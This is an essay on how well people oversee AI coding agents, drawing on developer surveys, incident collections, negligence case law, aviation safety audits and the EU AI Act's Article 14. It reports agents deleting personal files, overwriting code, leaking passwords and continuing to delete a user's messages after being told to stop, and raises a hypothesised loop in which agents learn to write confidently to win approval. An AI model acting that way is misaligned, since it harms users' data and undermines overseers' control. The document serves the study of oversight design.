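Wu and colleagues asked developers how they reviewed the agent's code and how they approved its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. How carefully developers reviewed code therefore did little to predict how carefully they reviewed commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that code is easier to check because it stays on the screen and can be reread,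 while developers deciding whether to approve a command have to predict what it will do.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The researchers suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions this way, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Lax approval may also cause incidents, which people then know about. The survey doesn't show which came first, and only 46 people knew of no incidents.

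People who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported more approval without close review than others for six of the seven types of action. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experienced people relax only where it is safe. Wu and colleagues caution, though, that approving a familiar action without close review can be reasonable, and that they recorded a habit rather than a mistake.

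This would matter less if developers were watching the agent instead. More than half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they were, and 69% of Salerno and colleagues' said they interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary. But 40% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents also let it run with little active monitoring. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people who watch and interrupt pay less attention to prompts, but leave the question open. They also checked whether developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated by using more safeguards, and found no sign that they did.

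Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found even less monitoring. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put effort into configuring agents beforehand, planning the task with them and reviewing the result, but rarely monitored them while they ran. Most did not deliberately look at the agent's reasoning. When reviewing the result, developers took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

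The interviews took place in July and August 2025, a year before the two surveys, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Monitoring may have become more common as tasks grew longer. People may also tick "I watch and intervene" on a survey more readily than they can describe doing it in an hour-long interview.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts "necessary adaptations" to systems that are too fast and complex to follow completely. Some of what they heard supports this defence of expert practice. One developer read and approved every line for serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on. Matching effort to the stakes is good judgement. But the researchers didn't measure what the shortcuts missed, so we can't tell from their study whether the shortcuts are safe, even if developers need them to finish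 the work.

### When agents damage files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* instead starts from a collection of 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. It classifies 158 as incidents with confirmed harm and the rest as demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Some agents deleted personal documents, and others overwrote code with placeholders or leaked passwords.

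The user's review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval, and in 31, a prompt appeared but told the user too little. For example, a prompt may show a routine-looking command that runs a script without showing what the script does. Paying attention wouldn't have helped these users. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, so its experiment measured how often people fail to look, but not how often looking doesn't help. Real prompts involve both problems, so the 13.6% could be too high for the commands that are hardest to understand.

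In 40% of the reports with information on recovery, the loss was permanent. In about 83% of the reports with information on when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed immediately. That figure is almost certainly too high for agents in general, because people can't report a leak they never discover. The reports also can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions with automatic approval ran without trouble.

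### Should people or machines do the checking?

One response is to make people better at overseeing agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they blame the design of agents. An agent produces more than anyone can follow and asks the user to judge each step while also doing their own work. As people hand over more, they practise less and lose track of what is going on, so they are least prepared when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

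They also worry about a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write that way. This is plausible, but they present it as a potential problem and don't show that it has happened.

Their remedies include asking people to write down their own view before seeing the agent's, enforcing breaks, rotating reviewers, and ensuring that the person who approves is not the person who benefits. They would also plant known errors in the agent's output, and a reviewer who missed one would take a break or be retrained. Anthropic's one-off experiment would then become a routine check. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

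Anthropic's data support part of this diagnosis. Reviewers who saw more prompts caught less, but they caught only 17% to begin with, so breaks and rotation alone would probably not help enough. The other remedies might help enough, especially clearer prompts and far fewer of them, but Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate how much they would raise the catch rate of people who supervise agents. Evidence that long use of AI erodes skill is also mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed.

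Anthropic and Cursor, another maker of coding agents, have automated the routine checking. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe Cursor's version, which is now the default for new users. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations. These figures show that the check is convenient, but Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of dangerous actions it catches. Cursor, like Anthropic, has an interest in fewer prompts.

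For clearly dangerous commands, the evidence favours the automated check. It doesn't tire, and the gap between 89% and 13.6% is large enough to allow for a lot of bias in the experiment. But a blind spot in a check that runs in millions of sessions affects all of them, whereas one reviewer's lapse affects one project, and an attacker who finds the blind spot can exploit it repeatedly. The overall catch rate doesn't measure this risk.

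Limiting the damage an agent can do makes both kinds of reviewer less important. The researchers who studied the 290 reports built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It requires approval in advance only for sensitive files, since nobody can undo a leak. Agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. Developers seem to want something like this, since 59% of the answers when Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant more autonomy called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

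A final review still depends on a person reading it, and people may skim a long list of changes the way they skim approval prompts. But the review comes only once, at the end, and shows what happened to the files rather than a command the user has to interpret. A test with planted dangerous commands could measure whether people catch more that way.

None of these designs removes people completely. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Someone who sees one such request a week may read it carefully, as most users seem to read plans. But they may also be out of practice, as Bainbridge's argument would predict. A single missed command can also do more harm in these requests than in routine ones.

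## How courts, regulators and safety programmes test practice before adopting it

Courts were deciding how much weight to give expert practice long before anyone ran planted tests. In a negligence case, a judge or jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and defendants often argue that they did what everyone else in their trade does. American and English courts accept this custom as evidence but have disagreed about when it is conclusive.

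### Tugs without working radios

The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a Second Circuit appeal about two coal barges that sank in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were each towing three barges north, and each lost the last one. Around midnight, in fair weather, they had passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds that evening. Neither captain heard it, because the only radios on board were their own and weren't working.

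Judge Learned Hand held two tugs unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, even though only one tug company supplied its boats with them. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts must ultimately decide what is required. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of barges had no other way to learn of some dangers.

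Hand also found that there was no custom, since some tugs had radios and others didn't, though lawyers often cite the case as one in which a court overruled custom. The trial judge, however, had described carrying a radio as almost universal on coastal tugs. Both findings can be right if captains were buying radios that the tugs' owners wouldn't provide. The captains would then have recognised the radio's value before the owners did.

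Hand himself relied on expert practice. Four other tows had sheltered behind the breakwater that afternoon, and he thought courts seldom get such good evidence of what impartial experts believe. Those captains had some warning from the morning forecast, which was milder than the one the *Hooper* and *Montrose* missed. Their choices weren't fully independent, because the first captain's example influenced the others. Still, experienced people's choices are better evidence of prudence when they have a forecast to act on.

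### When a court overrode the specialists

The Washington Supreme Court's *Helling v. Carey* (1974) gave custom much less weight. Barbara Helling had been seeing two eye specialists for years before one of them first measured the pressure in her eyes, in October 1968, and found glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had little vision left. Experts for both sides agreed that specialists didn't routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court still held the doctors negligent, without leaving the question to a jury, because the test was cheap and harmless and could have saved her sight.

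The judges compared the price of one test with the loss of one person's sight. Glaucoma affects 2–3% of people over 40, so doctors would have to test 33 to 50 of them to find one case. Among people under 40, they would have to test about 25,000. If a test cost $10, finding one case would cost at most $500 in the older group and $250,000 in the younger one. Saving someone's sight might well be worth $250,000, but the court didn't make this calculation. It also didn't account for false alarms, although a concurring judge noted that a high reading has to be followed up with other tests.

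The custom may have been less settled than the experts said. A later survey by the law professor Jerry Wiley suggested that many specialists in Washington had already been testing younger patients. If so, the experts had described the profession's rule to the court instead of what its members did. Similarly, hospitals have reported completing surgical checklists that observers didn't see completed.

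According to the law firm Brandon J. Broderick, the state legislature passed a statute the following year to restore the old rule, and no other state has formally adopted the decision. But the same court held in 1983 that the standard was what a reasonably prudent practitioner would do, not merely what practitioners usually do (summarised in LexPlug's *Harris v. Groth*).

### From Bolam to Bolitho

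English courts started out much more deferential. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which the doctor gave without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital.

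Forty years later, the House of Lords added a condition in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup when his breathing failed and his heart stopped, leaving him with severe brain damage. A senior doctor hadn't come when a nurse called her. She said she wouldn't have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and the expert witnesses disagreed about whether the decision not to do so would have been acceptable.

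The Lords held that a judge may reject a body of professional opinion if nobody can show that it is "reasonable or responsible" (judgment quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*). The experts must have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a logically defensible conclusion. The Lords expected judges to reject expert opinion on these grounds very rarely. In this case they found the defence experts' view logical, and the defence won at every level (Timms' *Clinical Negligence*, a solicitors' page).

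*Bolitho* is a modest safeguard. It would expose a practice that nobody can justify, but it could miss one whose justification is logical but wrong. NASA's engineers, for example, could explain why they thought O-ring damage was acceptable.

In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court went further, deciding that doctors' custom doesn't settle which risks a patient should hear about before treatment. That depends partly on what the patient cares about, which isn't a medical question.

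### Epstein's defence of custom

The legal scholar Richard Epstein, in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992), defended custom against Hand's approach. He would trust custom where the parties bargain with each other and distrust it where strangers bear the harm.

Suppose a radio costs a tug company $100 a year and saves its customers $500 a year in lost barges. The customers should be willing to pay up to $500 more for a tug with a radio, so the company gains by installing one. So if tugs generally don't have radios, perhaps radios aren't worth the money, and a judge who sees only one shipwreck has little basis for saying otherwise. But if the $500 loss falls on people who never deal with the company, nobody pays it to install the radio, and the custom will be too lax. Bederman (2012) similarly notes in *Torts* that the two sides in an accident case are usually strangers, so shared expectations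 tend to count for little.

The owner of the barges had hired the tugs under a towing contract, so on this view the tug companies' custom deserved respect. But a barge owner may not know whether a tug's radio works, and it can't bargain for something it can't check. Bargaining also takes time, so the custom may reflect what radios cost several years earlier. The same objections apply to medicine, where patients bargain with doctors but usually can't judge the treatment.

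Epstein's distinction matches one condition for trusting expert practice, which is that users should suffer the consequences of the failures they risk. When a programmer's agent exposes customers' data, those customers have usually had no chance to bargain over the risk.

### The new American standard for doctors

American courts have traditionally deferred heavily to doctors' customary practice. The 1986 article *Altering the Standard of Care* describes an "almost irrebuttable presumption of due care" for doctors who followed prevailing professional standards.

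In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, approved its first restatement of the law on medical malpractice. Courts often cite restatements, though they aren't bound by them. This one defines the standard of care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, as quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025).

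Judging a practice by whether it is competent, rather than whether it is usual, can make a big difference. Some doctors at Johns Hopkins skipped precautions when putting in central lines, which was common, but few of them would have called it competent.

But the profession still has a large influence on the standard. Patients normally need an expert witness to show that a doctor fell short. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* describes the new standard as "informed, but not determined" by custom, and the restatement's commentary calls *Helling* anomalous. Doctors can cite an authoritative guideline as evidence that they took reasonable care, but patients can't use it to prove that a doctor didn't, which leaves doctors room to depart from a guideline for good reason.

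It's too early to say how much will change. By one law professor's count, about 40% of states already used the language of reasonable care. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog, no reported court opinion was known to have examined the restatement as of March 2025. The journal article summarised in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) warns doctors that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice.

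Courts also usually see a practice only after it has hurt somebody, a problem that a better definition can't fix. The judges in *Helling* saw a patient who had lost her sight, but not the thousands for whom the test would have found nothing. Safety programmes try to examine practice earlier, during ordinary work.

### Observers in the cockpit

In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on normal flights and records the hazards the crew meets, the mistakes they make and how they deal with both. Pilots can refuse to take part, the observer doesn't record names, and the airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s, partly because pilots behave unusually well when an examiner is on board.

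Robert Helmreich, who led the Texas group, published results in 2000 that partly support both sides of the debate about expert practice. Deliberate departures from procedure made up just over half of all recorded errors, but only about 2% of them had consequences, such as a further error or an aircraft at the wrong height, compared with about 69% of errors due to lack of skill. Pilots seem to have been fairly good at choosing which rules they could break. However, crews that deliberately broke rules also made more errors of other kinds, either because rule-breaking may encourage carelessness or because careless crews may break more rules. A few hundred flights are also far too few to show whether a habit occasionally causes a crash.

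Airlines can also repeat the audit. Continental Airlines audited its flights in 1996, trained its pilots in managing errors, and audited its flights again in 2000. It reported 70% fewer approaches that failed to meet its stability criteria. There was no comparison group, so the training may not account for the whole drop. The figure also shows only that crews met the criteria more often, not whether the criteria were right.

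### Confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a Virginia hillside, killing all 92 people on board. The crew thought their clearance allowed them to descend, while the controller expected them to stay higher until they had passed the hills. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA pilots.

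The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports them within ten days.

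Reports can reveal a hazard that nobody thought to look for and how it came about, but they can't show how common it is, because people choose what to report. In a 2011 study of three American hospitals, David Classen and colleagues combined several detection methods and found 393 cases in which care had harmed a patient. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four of them. A company that received few reports about its coding agent would therefore have little reason to assume that the agent rarely causes problems.

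### False threats in real luggage

At many airports, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The machine then displays a message that the threat was fake if the screener pressed the alarm, or that the screener missed it if not. Unlike audits and reports, this measures the share of threats that screeners catch, and can do so for each screener, type of weapon and time of day.

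In 2016, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez analysed several months of these records from an international airport. They found that when bags were arriving quickly, screeners detected fewer threats the longer they had been on shift. An airport could respond by shortening shifts at busy times. Real bombs are so rare that it would hardly have noticed the problem without the false images.

The images may also make screeners better at finding threats. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching pictures of luggage missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. Inserting false threats makes targets more common, which should keep screeners looking. If it does, the measured catch rate applies only while the airport keeps inserting them.

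False images test only how well someone reads an X-ray, so a good score doesn't mean that the whole checkpoint is secure. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered body searches as well as luggage.

### Deciding whether a deviation is an improvement

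When an organisation learns that practice differs from procedure, it has to decide which to change. Hale and Borys put monitoring and adaptation at the centre of their cycle for managing rules. The organisation works out which hazards need a rule, drafts the rule with the people who will follow it, tests it, trains them to use it and watches what they do. When they depart from the rule, they discuss the departure openly with their supervisors, who bring in technical, safety and legal experts. The organisation can then enforce, revise or scrap the rule, and it keeps monitoring.

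The reviewers can't tell an improvement from a violation unless they know what hazard the rule was meant to control. If the new practice controls that hazard at least as well, wherever people are likely to use it, they should change the rule. If it doesn't, they should find out why people do it before tightening enforcement, because staff will keep breaking a rule they don't have time to follow.

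Unstable approaches show how this could work. One purpose of the limit is to leave the crew enough height to climb away, and Blajev and Curtis calculate that this means deciding by 300 feet. A pilot who becomes stable at 400 feet may therefore have found a reasonable improvement, but one who continues an unstable approach below 300 feet is taking a risk the calculation doesn't support.

NASA's reviews of O-ring damage showed that discussion alone doesn't prevent drift, so reviewers also need independent evidence, such as a calculation or a planted test. Hale and Borys make a good case for their cycle, but they proposed it as something to be tested in the field, so it is not a proven method.

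### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets credit. This requirement would generally not cover a coding agent working on ordinary software.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for problems, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it safely. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context.

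Article 14 requires a specific check in only one case. If a system identifies someone remotely, for example from their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Suppose each of the two people would wrongly accept 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 4%. If the second person defers to the system in the same cases as the first, the figure stays at 20%. The 2010 review of automation complacency found over-reliance on automated advice in teams as well as individuals, so the real figure is probably between 4% and 20%.

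Article 14 also names automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the Act appears to be the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They doubt that awareness is enough. The 2010 review concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias, which supports their doubt.

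Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the duty falls on the provider, while the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must choose competent overseers, but it also controls other causes of the bias, such as how the work is organised. Enforcement will be difficult too, because proving that an overseer relied on the system too much requires knowing the right decision, and many decisions have no known right answer.

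None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

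One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow an official "harmonised" standard are presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard had been published, on quality management. What counts as effective oversight is therefore still largely undecided.

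### Three kinds of rule

A rule can prescribe an action such as approval, require that someone be able to intervene, or require a measured catch rate. Each can be satisfied by oversight that doesn't work, but in different ways:

| Rule | What an inspector can check | What could pass and still fail in use |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The log of approvals | Someone who clicks without reading |
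| A person can intervene | Access, training and a working stop button | Someone who isn't watching |
| Oversight stops a set share of planted hazards | Test results | Someone who is good only at the planted kind |

Requiring approval guarantees that the system waits for a person, and leaves a record of who allowed what. This is useful for a few irreversible decisions. But it doesn't guarantee that the person reads the request. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands. Writing the requirement into law also prevents experienced users from replacing it with a better way of working.

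Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to intervene. Anthropic also favoured this approach when it advised policymakers against requiring approval of every action. It leaves people free to work out how to supervise a new technology. An inspector can test compliance by pressing the stop button and timing the response, which might have caught the fault in the agent that kept deleting a researcher's messages after she told it to stop. But such a rule can't ensure that anyone is ready to intervene. Some Tesla owners filmed themselves asleep in their cars, although they had a brake pedal. Some harm also happens too fast for anyone to react.

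Requiring a catch rate comes closest to requiring that oversight works. It also lets a company choose between people, an automated check or both. Article 14 is less flexible because it requires that people be able to oversee the system even if an automated check would catch more.

To be 95% confident that a reviewer catches at least 90% of hazards, a regulator would need the reviewer to pass at least 29 tests in a row. A reviewer who catches exactly 90% would do that with probability 0.9²⁹, which is just under 5%. If one prompt in 100 is a planted test, 29 tests take 2,900 prompts. Even a reviewer who catches 95% of hazards would have only a 23% chance of passing all 29. Pooling results across a team would require fewer tests per person, but could hide a reviewer who never looks.

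The regulator must also limit false alarms. The planted hazards have to change, because reviewers may learn to recognise them, as Tesla drivers learned to predict when their reminders would come. The right catch rate depends on the stakes and the burden of checking, as in the checking rule, so a single figure for every system would make little sense.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares a checklist based on Article 14 with tests of whether overseers catch errors. An auditor could quickly tick off a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias without learning whether the oversight works. Realistic tests would show that, but they need expert researchers, may not carry over from one workplace to another, and might have to be repeated after each update. They are also much harder to design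 for disputed judgements, such as whether a hiring decision was fair, than for clear errors, such as a command that deletes a customer database.

As a compromise, Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding tests if the results aren't clear enough. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The children's hospital that wrongly reported full compliance with the surgical checklist, for example, would not have been tested. Testing a random sample of the organisations that pass would catch some of these cases and cost much less than testing every organisation.

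A regulator that doesn't yet know what catch rate is realistic could first require companies to run planted tests and publish the results, then set a minimum rate later. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require companies to do either, though the unfinished standards still could.
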